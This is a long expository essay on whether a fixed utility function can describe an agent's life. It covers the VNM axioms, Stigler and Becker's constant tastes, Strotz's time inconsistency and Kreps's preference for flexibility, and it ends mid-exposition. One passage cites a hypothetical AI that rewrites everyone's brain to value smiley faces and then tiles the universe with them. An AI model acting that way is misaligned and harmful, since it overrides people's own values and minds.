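# Can one fixed utility function describe an agent's whole history?

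## What a utility function is and what the question about birth asks

In decision theory, a utility function assigns numbers to the things an agent can get or bring about, such that the agent prefers whatever has the higher expected number (the average of the possible numbers, weighted by their probabilities). Economists, philosophers and computer scientists use such functions to describe people, firms and machines, and very often they give the agent a single function that stays constant for as long as the model runs. But people acquire tastes and lose them, and before they existed they had none. The question "What was your utility function before you were born?" raises this as an objection. If one function describes an agent's whole history, there should be an answer for the time before the agent existed, and it is hard to see what that answer could be.

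How much damage the objection does depends on what a utility function is, and on what someone means by calling one fixed.

### Preference comes before utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which an agent ranks X above Y. The objects of preference may be goods, outcomes, dated outcomes or entire histories. Much of the argument over fixed utility depends on which of these a writer means.

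Until about 1900, economists mostly took utility to be a quantity of pleasure, and they explained a person's preference for X over Y by saying that X gave her more of it. The Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could accurately measure pleasure, so social scientists should confine themselves to comparisons. His argument made preference the basic notion and utility a way of writing preferences down. In 1938 Paul Samuelson went further and proposed to define preference by choice alone, with no mention of mental states, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that economists have largely not followed him. A workable middle position is to count a ranking as a preference if it shows in choice or in a disposition to choose.

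Someone who chooses tea over coffee reveals only an order of preference, and any pair of numbers with tea higher records it equally well, whether 2 and 1 or 500 and −27. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* raises this difficulty by asking what it means to say that an outcome has utility 5. Expected values need more than an order, because an average depends on the distances between the numbers. Frank Ramsey saw in 1926 that choices under uncertainty supply those distances. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a simpler version of the idea in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), and their version became standard.

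### Lotteries and the four axioms

Von Neumann and Morgenstern worked with lotteries. EconPort's *Von Neumann-Morganstern Expected Utility Theory* defines a lottery as a probability distribution over a known, finite set of outcomes, which can be sums of money, goods or events. For example, Mara, an invented nine-year-old girl, can spend an hour playing chess, dancing, or sitting in a waiting room. She likes chess best and the waiting room least. "Chess if the coin lands heads, the waiting room if it lands tails" is a lottery. An hour of chess for certain is also a lottery, with all the probability on one outcome.

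The theorem requires four things of a person's ranking of lotteries.

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, she prefers one or is indifferent between them. Offered chess or dancing, Mara may shrug, but she may not find the two impossible to compare.
- Transitivity: if she ranks L at least as high as M, and M at least as high as N, she ranks L at least as high as N. Mara puts chess above dancing and dancing above the waiting room, so she puts chess above the waiting room.
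- Continuity: if M lies between L and N in her ranking, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good to her as M. There is a chance of chess, with the waiting room as the alternative, that Mara would swap evenly for a certain hour of dancing.
- Independence: she ranks L at least as high as M if and only if she ranks "L with probability p, otherwise N" at least as high as "M with probability p, otherwise N". Since Mara prefers chess to dancing, she also prefers "heads chess, tails waiting room" to "heads dancing, tails waiting room".

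People have disputed all four. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example against completeness is someone who cannot say whether she would prefer the death of two particular acquaintances or of one particular friend. Its example against transitivity is a series of a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the one before. A drinker cannot taste the difference between one cup and the next, so she is indifferent between them, but she clearly prefers the first cup to the last.

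The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump. A stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay ten cents to swap a stamp for one she prefers. She starts with A. A dealer trades her C for A, then B for C, then A for B, which leaves her with the stamp she started with and thirty cents less. The argument assumes that a stamp and a sum of money can be ranked together as a single thing, and that some further payment is always worth making for the next swap, whatever she has already paid. A critic can reject either assumption.

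Independence is probably the most disputed axiom now. *Geometric Rationality is Not VNM Rational* ("VNM" stands for von Neumann and Morgenstern) rejects it in favour of a weaker standard, under which an agent can strictly prefer a lottery to each of its possible outcomes. An agent who satisfies all four axioms never does that. *On The Independence Axiom* suggests that the agents most stable under their own reflection may be the ones who violate independence.

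None of this settles the question about birth. An agent whose preferences violate independence has no utility function whose expected value she maximizes, but she can still rank outcomes and have a function that represents the ranking with numbers. Both kinds of function require her to have preferences.

### What the theorem proves

If Mara's preferences satisfy the axioms, there is a function U on outcomes such that she ranks lottery L at least as high as lottery M exactly when the expected value of U is at least as great under L as under M. Conversely, anyone who maximizes the expected value of some function satisfies the axioms.

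The proof constructs U by assigning 0 to the worst outcome and 1 to the best. The utility of any other outcome is the chance of the best outcome, with the worst as the alternative, that the agent would consider exactly as good as getting that outcome for certain. At nine, Mara thinks a guaranteed hour of dancing is exactly as good as a one-in-three chance of chess with the waiting room otherwise. So the waiting room gets 0, dancing one third and chess 1. Multiplying by 3 gives 0, 1 and 3, which are easier to work with. These utilities also predict choices she hasn't yet been offered. An even chance of chess or the waiting room has an expected utility of 1.5, which is more than 1, so she will take that gamble over a guaranteed hour of dancing.

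Multiplying by 3 was harmless because U is unique only up to scale and zero point. If U describes an agent's preferences, so does aU + b for any a above 0 and any b, and no other function does. Celsius and Fahrenheit likewise describe the same temperatures with different scales and zero points. It is therefore meaningful to say that one gap in Mara's utilities is twice another, but saying that chess is three times as good as dancing is meaningful only if someone has already decided that the waiting room counts as zero.

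Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738 that people maximize an expected utility. HET Website's *The von Neumann-Morgenstern Expected Utility Theory* calls von Neumann and Morgenstern's later hypothesis formally identical to his, with a somewhat different interpretation. Von Neumann and Morgenstern were new in deriving the utility from preferences. They claimed little for the result, writing that they had "practically defined numerical utility" as whatever one may legitimately take expectations of. *VNM expected utility theory* accordingly classes theirs as a decision utility, one that characterizes how an agent decides. Mara need not feel U, consult it, or know that it exists.

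### One ranking, no date

The axioms contain no time variable. They constrain a single ranking, and the construction of U assumes that all the answers about even swaps come from that ranking. The axioms do not determine whether the agent will still have the same ranking next year.

At nine, Mara valued an hour of chess at 3 and an hour of dancing at 1. At fifteen, she values chess at 3 and dancing at 4, with the waiting room still at 0. No single function over {chess, dancing} fits both ages, because U(chess) would have to be greater than U(dancing) to fit her at nine and smaller to fit her at fifteen. Rescaling doesn't help, because multiplying both values by a positive number and adding a constant never changes which is larger.

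The theorem gives no common scale for the utilities of two people, or of one person at two ages, so comparing Mara's earlier and later figures can't tell us whether chess or dancing rose or fell. In the figures as given, chess stayed where it was and dancing rose. But the theorem also lets us divide the later figures by 4, which puts chess at 0.75 and dancing at 1, and then dancing has stayed where it was and chess has fallen. Both versions describe the same preferences at fifteen. Her order of preference did change, and so did the swaps she would accept. At fifteen she thinks a certain hour of chess is exactly as good as a three-in-four chance of dancing.

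Mara breaks no axiom at nine or at fifteen. Suppose she has a long-dated ticket for a dancing class. At nine she pays ten cents to exchange it for a chess ticket, and at fifteen she pays ten cents to change it back. She ends up with her original ticket and twenty cents less. The stamp collector lost money in a similar way, but the collector held her circular preferences all at once, whereas Mara had an orderly ranking at each age. To show that Mara was inconsistent, a critic would have to combine her answers at nine and at fifteen into one ranking, and nothing in the axioms justifies doing that.

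It may well be true that preferences must belong to somebody, and that the axioms make little sense unless a persisting mind has those preferences. But it doesn't follow that the preferences last as long as the mind does.

The four axioms imply that an agent maximizes expected utility, but not that its utility function is permanent. *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options* makes permanence part of the definition. It uses "VNM agent" to mean an entity with a fixed utility function that always picks the option with the most expected utility, and adds in parentheses, "Stably. Forever." The essay also expresses doubt that every mind would grow into such an agent.

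### Three claims in one word

"Fixed" can make at least three different claims about an agent, and defenders and critics of fixed utility are often talking about different ones.

The momentary claim is that the agent has some definite utility function at each time, though the function may change over time. The claim holds for Mara, who has one function at nine and another at fifteen.

The lifelong claim is that the same function describes her at every time in her life. It is a fallacy, and an easy one to commit without noticing, to infer this from the claim that at every time some function describes her. The two claims differ only in the order of their quantifiers. More exactly, the lifelong claim is that there is one U such that her function at any time t equals aU + b for some a above 0, where a and b may vary with t. Mara is a counterexample as long as the objects of her preferences are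 chess and dancing.

The whole-history claim changes the objects being ranked to complete histories. A single function can then rank "chess at nine, then dancing at fifteen" above the alternatives, with the change of taste as one more fact inside the history. Whether such a function has any content is a separate dispute.

### The argument from birth

With these claims apart, the objection behind the question can be set out in steps.

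1. A utility function describes an agent's preferences. Where there are no preferences, there is nothing for it to describe.
2. Before a person's birth (or her conception, if birth seems too late) there was nobody to have her preferences.
3. So at that time there was nothing from which anyone could have read off her utility function.
4. Later she does have preferences. Suppose that a utility function describes them.
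5. Either that function began at some time, or it was there all along, hidden.
6. If it began, it did not hold at every time, and whoever calls it fixed owes a reason for counting from that beginning rather than from some later change.
7. If it was hidden, no choice and no disposition to choose is evidence for it.
8. So the claim that one fixed function has held at every time is either false or unsupported.

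The argument depends mostly on premise 1, which is secure if utility is what von Neumann and Morgenstern took it to be, but less secure for an agent that contains its utility function as a working part. An engineer could write a table of scores into a machine before switching it on. The table would then exist before the machine's first choice, though it would still have begun when the engineer wrote it. Nobody has found a table like that in a human being.

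Premise 2 looks safe, even against the objection that Mara had a constant utility function before she was born. The axioms permit a constant function, which describes an agent who is indifferent between all outcomes. But indifference is itself a ranking. An indifferent agent has compared chess with dancing, or would if asked, and ranks them equally. Before her birth, Mara did not rank any outcomes, even as equal. Completeness therefore failed for every pair of outcomes, and without completeness she had no utility function, constant or otherwise.

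The time at which someone has a preference can also differ from the time the preference is about. At thirty, Mara may wish that her grandmother had emigrated sooner. Her utility function at thirty then assigns numbers to events that happened before she was born, but that does not mean she had the function when they happened. It is ordinary for a person's present utility function to cover the distant past, but the question about birth concerns a function that someone is supposed to have had back then.

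The argument separately addresses the existence of an owner, the evidence, and the choice of a date. These points differ greatly in how much they bear on the three claims.

The point about existence rules out the least. It doesn't affect the momentary claim, which covers only moments at which there is an agent, or the lifelong claim, if its defender means a life and nothing longer. It does count against someone who says "always". Whether it counts against a function over whole histories depends on whether that function is supposed to be something Mara has or only a description of her. A biographer can describe a life from its beginning even if the description did not exist when the life began.

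A more serious problem is that a lifelong utility function is hard to test. A momentary function can be tested, at least roughly, by offering Mara choices this afternoon and checking whether her answers are consistent. The obvious evidence counts against a lifelong function, since she once chose chess and now chooses dancing. Its defender has to say that the real objects of her preference lie behind those choices, and then show how anyone could identify them. A function over whole histories is even harder to test, because Mara gets only one history and nobody ever sees her choose between two complete ones.

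Explanations that appeal to utility can become untestable, as an everyday case from *Morality is not about willpower* shows. On its account, a person will lose weight if the utility she expects from being thinner, even discounted for delay, outweighs the utility of good food now. This is a substantive claim about dieting if we can find out what she expects without looking at whether she loses the weight. If we can't, the claim fits both the woman who loses weight and the woman who doesn't, and no observation could count against it. A hidden utility function from before birth has the same problem, with even less behaviour to infer it from.

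Choosing a date is especially hard for a defender of the lifelong claim. If Mara's function began at some point, the defender must explain why it began at birth, when she could not have told chess from dancing, or why at nine rather than fifteen. *Delayed Gratification vs. a Time-Dependent Utility Function* approaches the problem from the time of choice. It asks whether the function an agent has at that time has preferred status, or whether it would be good to build an AI that first rewrites everyone's brain to value a universe tiled with tiny smiley faces above all else, and then tiles it. One respondent imagines an intruder who plans to rewire your brain tonight so that you become intent on mass murder, and suspects that you would be alarmed to hear of it.

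Most people will share the suspicion, which suggests that an agent judges coming changes by her present preferences. But those preferences can differ each time she chooses. The nine-year-old may judge her coming taste for dancing by her love of chess, and the fifteen-year-old may look back and judge the chess with equal authority. This fits the momentary claim, and some philosophers hold that utility belongs to a moment. It doesn't support the lifelong claim, because it doesn't identify one age whose ranking should stand for all the others. A function over whole histories doesn't need to favour an age, though somebody must still decide where a history starts.

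Choosing a better starting date therefore does little to defend the claim that one utility function describes Mara's whole life. A more promising defense is that her tastes never changed, and that chess and dancing were never what she was ranking.

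## 1938 to 1996: economists treat tastes as constant

Two Chicago economists worked out that defence in the 1970s, but it depends on an older idea of utility, based on choices rather than feelings. In 1938 Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice because he wanted to drop "the last vestiges of the utility analysis" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). His approach, which economists call revealed preference, starts from purchases, prices and budgets. Its basic rule of consistency is that if a shopper buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another, she never buys the second when she can still afford the first. Samuelson could derive only part of the standard theory of demand from this rule. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker derived the rest by extending the rule to chains of purchases. Economists could then derive a utility function from purchases, and purchases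 from a utility function, without asking what the shopper felt.

In *Objects of revealed preference*, Schwarz describes a version of revealed preference theory that relies on an agent's dispositions, meaning what the agent would pick from each range of goods. Economists often assume that the utility function representing these dispositions is the agent's true one.

Mara's record as a whole breaks Samuelson's rule, because she could have bought either ticket for the same price at both ages and switched from one to the other. An economist who wants to give her a utility function can split the record in two somewhere between those ages, or say that an hour of dancing at fifteen is a different good from an hour of dancing at nine. The rule gives no reason to prefer either option.

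Milton Friedman's essay *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953) made the second course easier to take. Friedman argued that economists should judge a theory by its predictions, not by how realistic its assumptions are. An expert billiards player makes his shots as if he had solved the equations of motion, though he may know no physics. Consumers may likewise choose as if they were maximizing a function that isn't in their heads. By this standard, a constant utility function is acceptable whenever it predicts well. But predicting well would not show that anyone has such a function, and Mara made no choices before her birth that it could predict.

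### Constant tastes and growing skill

Stigler and Becker (1977) proposed in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* that tastes are stable over time and much alike from one person to the next. Their title comes from the maxim that there is no disputing about tastes. Economists usually take the maxim to mean that once they have traced a dispute or a change in behaviour to tastes, they can leave the rest to psychologists. Stigler and Becker suggested instead that we do not argue over tastes for the same reason that we do not argue over the Rocky Mountains, which will be there next year and are the same for everybody. They admitted that no direct proof was possible, and asked readers to judge the hypothesis by how much behaviour it explained.

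The explanation treats a household as a small producer. People want "commodities", such as warmth, health or the enjoyment of music, which they make at home out of market goods, time and skill. Whether someone prefers a load of wood to a load of bricks depends on whether she means to heat a room or build a shelter, so a ranking of wood and bricks is a poor guide to what she cares about. The utility function covers only the commodities. Each commodity has a shadow price, which is the value of the goods and time the household needs to make one more unit.

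Their leading example is music. The Victorian economist Alfred Marshall had observed that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become, and he put this down to an alteration in the man. Stigler and Becker kept the man's tastes as they were and wrote down three relations, which hold at each age j:

- Utility is U(M, Z), where M is the amount of music appreciation he produces and Z stands for everything else he produces.
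- M depends on t, the time he gives to music, and on S, his "music capital". More of either yields more appreciation, and more capital also makes each extra hour more productive.
- S(j) = h(M(j−1), M(j−2), …, E(j)). His present capital depends on his past appreciation and on E, his education and other human capital.

The shadow price of a unit of appreciation at age j is then w/MP(j) − A(j). His wage w measures the value of an hour to him, and MP(j) is the appreciation one more hour yields. A(j) is the value of the time he will save later because listening now builds up his capital. Suppose his time is worth $12 an hour and a novice's hour yields one unit. Leaving A aside, a unit costs him $12. After years of listening, an hour yields four units, so the price falls to $3. He consumes more appreciation because it has become cheaper, but U has not changed.

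He may still spend less time on music. Ten units used to take him ten hours, and twenty now take five, so his hours go up only if he wants more than forty. Stigler and Becker concluded that people spend more and more time on music when their demand for appreciation is elastic, that is, when it responds strongly to price. Marshall's remark about growing taste does not imply this. A(j) also shrinks towards zero as life runs out, because fewer years remain in which to use the capital, so the incentive to build it up weakens in old age.

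Mara fits this scheme easily if her utility at both ages is the number of units of enjoyment she gets. In this example, an hour of chess always produces 3 units, and an hour of dancing produces as many units as her skill, which is 1 at nine and 4 at fifteen. She picks chess at nine and dancing at fifteen because her ability to turn an hour of dancing into enjoyment has grown, and she would have switched on the day her skill passed 3.

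Mara's choice is harder to explain with constant tastes if she learns to dance by dancing. Suppose each free hour of dancing at nine adds a hundredth of a unit to what every later hour yields, and she will dance for 300 hours later. An hour of dancing at nine then yields 1 unit immediately and 3 units later, for a total of 4, compared with 3 for an hour of chess. A far-sighted Mara with constant tastes would have chosen dancing at nine. Since she didn't, a defender of constant tastes has to say that she did not look ahead, or that her skill came from something other than her free hours, such as compulsory lessons or growing up. The education term E allows for these other sources of skill, but someone would have to check whether they explain her improvement.

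Rescaling can turn her later figures into 0.75 for chess and 1 for dancing, so her choices also fit an explanation in which her dancing never improved and she came to enjoy chess less. The utility function is constant in this explanation too. Deciding between the two explanations would require watching her dance and play chess.

### Heroin, advertising and fashion

Stigler and Becker used constant tastes to explain even heroin addiction, which looks like the plainest case of a changed taste. In their model, the user makes euphoria with heroin. Past euphoria lowers his capital instead of raising it, so each further unit of euphoria costs him more. He therefore consumes less euphoria over time, but he may use more heroin. If a dose once gave 2 units and now gives 1, a user who cuts back from 10 units to 8 goes from five doses to eight. His heroin use rises when his demand for euphoria is inelastic,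 meaning that he cuts back only a little as its price rises. Stigler and Becker concluded that inelastic demand causes heroin addiction, whereas people commonly suppose that addiction makes demand inelastic. They also concluded that someone who takes heroin with accurate foresight is better off than he would be if others stopped him.

Constant tastes are hard to accept for a reader who thinks of preferences as states of the brain. Heroin acts on the brain, and it would be surprising if it changed the effect of a dose without changing what the user cares about. It would also be surprising if the brain's maturing between nine and fifteen left tastes unchanged. Stigler and Becker offered no evidence that tastes stay constant through such changes. They did not need any if Friedman was right that a model should be judged by its predictions and not by the realism of its assumptions, but then their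 model is no evidence that heroin users' tastes are constant.

On advertising, they argued against John Kenneth Galbraith, who held that its central function is to create wants that did not exist before. They replied that an advertisement changes what a buyer believes she gets. A buyer of x units of a product produces Z = g·x units of the commodity she wants, such as prestige, and advertising raises g. If she comes to believe that a $20 pair of shoes gives two units of prestige instead of one, the price of prestige falls from $20 to $10 a unit, and she buys more shoes though her tastes have not changed.

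In the usual theory, a firm in a perfectly competitive market gains nothing by advertising. In Stigler and Becker's model it can gain, and it gains more when demand for the underlying commodity is more elastic. They assume that firms in competitive markets can still make their products stand out. If competition makes that harder, the result may fail.

The weak point is that the buyer's knowledge may be, in their phrase, "real or fancied", so the extra prestige counts as output even if she only imagines it. Unlike shoes, imagined prestige has no obvious measure apart from the sales it is supposed to explain.

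Stigler and Becker explained custom and fashion in a similar way. They argued that when a society changes, the old adapt less than the young because they have fewer years left to make learning new skills worthwhile, not because they love tradition more. Fashions come and go because people want social distinction, and last year's style no longer provides it. I find the fashion example more convincing, since most of us can remember dressing to impress somebody.

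### Becker's extended utility function

In the 1977 model, skill affects only what a household can produce. Becker (1996), in *Accounting for Tastes*, put such influences into the utility function itself. He grouped them into a stock of personal capital, which comes from a person's past experiences, and a stock of social capital, which comes from the influence of other people. Utility at time t is then u(x(t), P(t), S(t)), where x is what the person consumes, P is her personal capital, and S is now her social capital. Her ranking of goods by themselves changes as the stocks change, but the extended function, which ranks combinations of goods and stocks, stays the same.

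Childhood affects adult choices through these stocks. Parents largely decide what a child eats, hears and practises, and she carries the resulting capital into adult life, when her parents no longer control her choices. Becker also argued that parents who hope for support in old age have a reason to bring up children who would feel guilty about withholding it. So adults with very different upbringings can rank goods very differently and still share one extended utility function.

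This suggests an answer to the question about birth. Before Mara was born she had no personal capital, but the extended function was the same as it is now, because it is the same for everyone. The trouble is that such a function was no more hers than anybody else's. It resembles a general law about how people respond to their histories, and a law can cover Mara's life without having belonged to her before her life began. What makes her preferences hers is the capital, and that did have a beginning. (Welfare economists have also put the causes of people's tastes into a ranking, though for the purpose of comparing one person with another.)

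Economists can rewrite any sequence of changing tastes as one constant utility function by adding an argument that records which tastes are in force. For example, Mara's utility might be 3c + P·d, where c is her hours of chess, d is her hours of dancing, and P rises from 1 to 4. Economists can treat P as a changing argument of a constant function or as a changing coefficient on dancing, and they will agree about every choice she makes. The claim that tastes are constant therefore has content only if someone says what P consists of and how it grows, and can measure it without looking at the choices it is meant to explain.

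### What could refute constant tastes?

Mises Daily's *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* gives the layman's objection that someone who liked chocolate ice cream last year and likes vanilla this year would ordinarily say her tastes have changed. Stigler and Becker can agree that she switched, but they have to explain the switch by a change in something other than her tastes. The difficulty is that nobody observes the constant tastes except through the stocks an economist has assumed.

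The editor of the *American Economic Review* had a similar worry before he published the article. He thought the section on advertising was the most original, but complained that the sections on addiction, habits and fads did not seem to yield hypotheses that anyone could refute, even in principle.

For addiction, the published article does propose a test. An economist can estimate how elastic the demand for a commodity is from what happens when the prices of its inputs rise. If use grows with exposure, high elasticity suggests a beneficial addiction such as music, and low elasticity a harmful one such as heroin. A tax should therefore cut music lovers' consumption a good deal but mostly take money from heroin addicts. These predictions can be tested, but a low elasticity among addicts would not favour constant tastes over changed ones, because someone who thinks that heroin creates a craving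 also expects addicts to be insensitive to price. The two accounts differ over whether the low elasticity came before the addiction or resulted from it. Distinguishing them would require measuring the elasticity of demand before exposure, which is much harder.

Impatience threatens the claim of constant tastes more directly. Stigler and Becker conceded in a footnote that stable preferences, applied consistently, imply no discounting of the future merely because it is the future. If someone cares more about consumption in 1984 as 1984 approaches, her tastes are changing. Stigler and Becker replied that they knew of no significant behaviour that assuming such impatience had helped explain. This reply concerns the assumption's usefulness and leaves open whether people are impatient.

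Grading Mara's dancing could test whether skill explains her case. If she is as clumsy at fifteen as she was at nine and dances anyway, skill is not the explanation. A defender of constant tastes might answer that the relevant capital is an ear for the music, or friends in the class. Either could be true and could be checked, but a defender who keeps naming a new kind of capital after each failed test is no longer making predictions.

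Stigler and Becker thought their opponents were in a worse position. They wrote that tastes provide "endless degrees of freedom" because economists can explain any behaviour by supposing that tastes have changed, and usually do this when their analysis has stalled. Explanations based on prices and incomes are more constrained, since economists have theorems about how demand responds to them. This is a good objection to anyone who offers a change of taste as the whole explanation. It is weaker against someone who has independent evidence of the change, and it applies to hidden stocks as much as to tastes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that household production functions are very difficult to determine. Stigler and Becker also left open why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart.

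### Bradley's three models

In *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, the philosopher Richard Bradley (2009) takes Becker's thesis to be that maximizing expected utility with fixed and universal tastes provides a general framework for explaining behaviour. To examine how far this idea extends, he compares three ways an agent's preferences might change, each allowing more to vary than the one before.

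Suppose Mara, at nine, is considering a Saturday club that she thinks is equally likely to be for chess or dancing. If chess has a utility of 3 for her and dancing has a utility of 1, the club has an expected utility of 2.

- In classical conditioning she learns something for certain, and her other beliefs adjust to it. A teacher tells her that the club is for dancing, and its value falls to 1. Her fundamental beliefs and desires have not changed.
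- In Jeffrey conditioning, named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, her probabilities can shift without her becoming certain of anything. She half-hears an announcement and now thinks dancing 80 per cent likely, so the club is worth 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4. Her fundamental desires are still fixed.
- In generalised conditioning the desires can change too. At fifteen, with the same 80 per cent and dancing at 4, she values the club at 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 3.8.

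Becker's thesis holds only if desires stay fixed in every case. Dietrich and List (2011) observe that standard models of rational choice have no place for genuine preference change. One can always try to make a case fit by describing the options more finely, so that "dancing with skill 1" and "dancing with skill 4" become different outcomes and Mara merely learns which is on offer. But Mara must then have beliefs and preferences about all the extra outcomes, including many she has never thought of. Bradley concludes that the assumptions needed to keep tastes fixed may be as ad hoc as the changes of taste they replace, and no better supported by evidence.

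Bradley's own most general model does not explain why Mara came to like dancing. Grüne-Yanoff classes Bayesian models of this sort as consistency-preservation models, which determine how an agent's other attitudes must adjust once one has changed. Stigler and Becker at least tried to give a cause. But Bradley shows that a model can be rigorous without fixed tastes, which removes one of the main reasons for insisting on them.

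### Can Mara discover her utility function?

In the modern theory, an economist assigns chess the higher utility because Mara chooses it. It is easy in this dispute to reverse that order and treat utility as something inside a person that makes her choose, a mistake the game theorist Ken Binmore calls the causal utility fallacy. *Consequentialism and Preference Formation in Economics and Game Theory* (2017) describes how students come to make it. Given the utilities of $100 and of nothing, they can calculate the utility of a coin toss for $100, and the calculation looks like an explanation of why someone wants the gamble, even though the utilities are only indices of preferences.

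If Binmore is right, Mara's utility function for chess and dancing changed between the ages of nine and fifteen without anyone operating on her brain. The function summarizes her choices, so it changes when they change enough. If she says at fifteen that she has discovered she always liked dancing better, then on Binmore's view there was no hidden function for her to discover.

None of this refutes Stigler and Becker. The causes in their account are prices, time and skill, and they can treat the constant function over commodities as one more summary of choices. But they cannot then say that Mara's tastes were really constant. Treating preferences as summaries also conflicts with how people explain choices. We say that Mara went to the class because she would rather dance, but if a preference only describes her choices, it cannot explain them.

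If utility summarises dispositions as well as past choices, people can also discover tastes they already had. Suppose Mara refused tango at nine, having never tried it, and chose it at fifteen. If she would have chosen it at nine after a single lesson, she already had the taste and can discover it at fifteen. If she would have disliked it even after the lesson, she has changed. Her record of choices is the same in both cases, and only a lesson at nine could have shown which was true.

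Economists who study such learning call it preference discovery. How much of it people need depends on how well they can predict what they will like. *Preference Discovery* reports that Tibor Scitovsky thought people were bad at this, while Becker thought they were good at it. Daniel Kahneman and Jackie Snell found in 1990 that people predict fairly well when an experience is familiar and close at hand. Predicting a change in one's own tastes is harder, and George Loewenstein and Daniel Adler found in 1995 that people failed at it.

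## 1956 to 2005: planning for tastes that are expected to change

Someone who expects her tastes to change has to plan for choices that she will make later, with preferences she doesn't have yet. Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, studied a simple version of this problem, in which a consumer's expectations about his future means and desires all come true. If he changes his mind, he can't put it down to surprise. He has a fixed stock of goods to use up between date 0 and date T, and at the present date τ he picks the consumption path C that maximizes

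Φ(τ) = ∫ λ(t − τ) · u[C(t), t] dt, with the integral running from 0 to T.

The function u gives the person's satisfaction from consuming C(t) at date t. The discount function λ gives each date a weight that depends on its distance from the present. Strotz's example was drinking champagne on 26 September. If the date matters because it is the person's birthday, that effect belongs in u and stays the same as the date approaches. Any discount because the champagne is still months away belongs in λ, and it changes as September gets closer.

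An agent is dynamically consistent if it later carries out the plan it earlier judged best. Strotz showed that his consumer is dynamically consistent in general only if λ(t) = k^t for some constant k, which means that the consumer discounts the future at a constant rate. The relative weight of any two dates then stays the same as they draw nearer.

Suppose Mara, at fifteen, can go dancing for an hour on Saturday, which is worth 4 to her, or for longer on Sunday, which is worth 6. She gives full weight to today and half weight to every later day. On Friday, Saturday's hour is worth 2 and Sunday's session is worth 3, so she plans to go on Sunday. When Saturday comes, dancing that day is worth 4 and waiting is still worth 3, so she goes on Saturday. If she had instead multiplied each value by 0.8 for every day of delay, she would have preferred Sunday's session both on Friday (3.84 to 3.2) and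 on Saturday (4.8 to 4).

Whether Mara's utility function changed overnight depends on how we define the outcomes she ranks. She reversed her ranking of two dated outcomes, Saturday's hour and Sunday's session. But u and λ stayed the same, and so did her ranking of "an hour today" and "a longer session tomorrow". A defender of fixed utility can point to that constancy, although it doesn't help Mara wait for Sunday's session.

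### Naive, committed and sophisticated planners

A consumer who doesn't notice the problem keeps making plans and abandoning them. Strotz called him a spendthrift, and economists now call him naive. A consumer who does notice may precommit, which means closing off later options so that he has to follow his plan. Strotz's examples were Christmas savings clubs with poor rates of return and his own decision to spread his salary over twelve months instead of nine, which gave up interest he could have used. A consumer who can't precommit may still plan consistently by choosing the best plan among those he would carry out, and economists now call him sophisticated.

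A naive Mara tells her friends on Friday that she will see them on Sunday, and then goes on Saturday. A sophisticated Mara who can commit herself gives away her Saturday ticket on Friday. If she can't get rid of the ticket, she knows she will use it and tells her friends not to expect her.

People's spending may not show which kind of planner they are. Suppose a consumer has $60 for three days, gets satisfaction ln c from spending c dollars in a day, and gives each later day half the weight of today. If he is naive, he spends $30 on the first day and plans to spend $15 on each of the others, but on the second day he spends $20, which leaves $10 for the third. A sophisticated consumer with the same weights also spends $30, $20 and $10, because with logarithmic satisfaction his foresight doesn't change how much he spends on the first day. Someone who maximizes 3 ln c₁ + 2 ln c₂ + ln c₃ from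 the start and never changes his mind spends the same amounts. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* examines when people with changing tastes behave as if they had a single unchanging utility function.

Offering the three consumers a chance on the first day to lock away $15 until the third day, for a small fee, would help to tell them apart. The sophisticated consumer accepts. The unchanging consumer refuses because he doesn't want to spend $15 on the third day, and the naive one refuses because he thinks he will spend $15 then anyway. Willingness to pay for commitment is therefore better evidence that a consumer expects his tastes to change than the spending itself.

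Strotz supposed that most of us are "born" overvaluing immediate satisfactions, and that our parents teach us to plan consistently. In some people the teaching changes the taste itself, so they don't need to precommit. Others only learn to behave as if their taste had changed, and still precommit when they can. So even on Strotz's account, a consistent adult may have acquired his discount function in childhood.

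### Hammond's potential addict

The economist Peter Hammond gave a starker example in *Changing Tastes and Coherent Dynamic Choice* (1976). A man is deciding whether to try an addictive drug. His decision tree has two choice points:

- At the first, he either abstains, which ends the matter, or tries the drug.
- At the second, which he reaches only by trying it, he either stops or carries on and becomes an addict.

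At the start, he would most like to try the drug and then stop. Abstaining comes second and addiction last. But once he has tried the drug, he would rather keep taking it than stop.

If he is naive, he tries the drug, intending to stop, and becomes an addict, the outcome he originally ranked last. If he is sophisticated, he works backwards from the later decision. He sees that if he tried the drug he would carry on and become an addict, so he abstains, which is the outcome he ranked second. To get the outcome he ranked first, he would have to arrange beforehand that he couldn't have more of the drug after trying it.

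Neither man acts on one constant ranking of the three outcomes. If he did, removing an outcome he didn't choose would not change his choice. The naive man ends up addicted when all three outcomes are available, but if stopping were impossible, leaving only abstaining and addiction, he would abstain. The sophisticated man abstains when all three are available, but he would try the drug if the supply were certain to run out after one dose, which rules out addiction.

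In Stigler and Becker's model of constant tastes and changing skill, a far-sighted heroin user is worse off if others stop him, whereas Hammond's sophisticated man would pay others to stop him. The sophisticated man's behaviour rules out a constant utility function defined only over abstaining, stopping and addiction, but not every constant utility function.

### Choosing a menu before knowing one's tastes

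Strotz thought people don't precommit more often because they are unsure of their future tastes and opportunities, so they will give something up to keep options open. *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (Kreps 1979) formalizes this willingness, and I think it is the strongest formal reply in defense of fixed utility. Kreps's agent ranks menus, which are sets of options from which she will later choose one. For a finite set of options, he made three assumptions about her ranking.

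- It is complete and transitive.
- A menu is at least as good as any smaller menu it contains.
- If adding certain options to a menu makes it no better, adding them to a larger menu that contains the first one makes that no better either.

Kreps proved that an agent satisfies these axioms exactly when there is a set S of taste states, and a utility U(b, s) for each option b in each state s, such that she ranks menus by

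V(menu) = the sum, over all states s in S, of the highest U(b, s) available in the menu.

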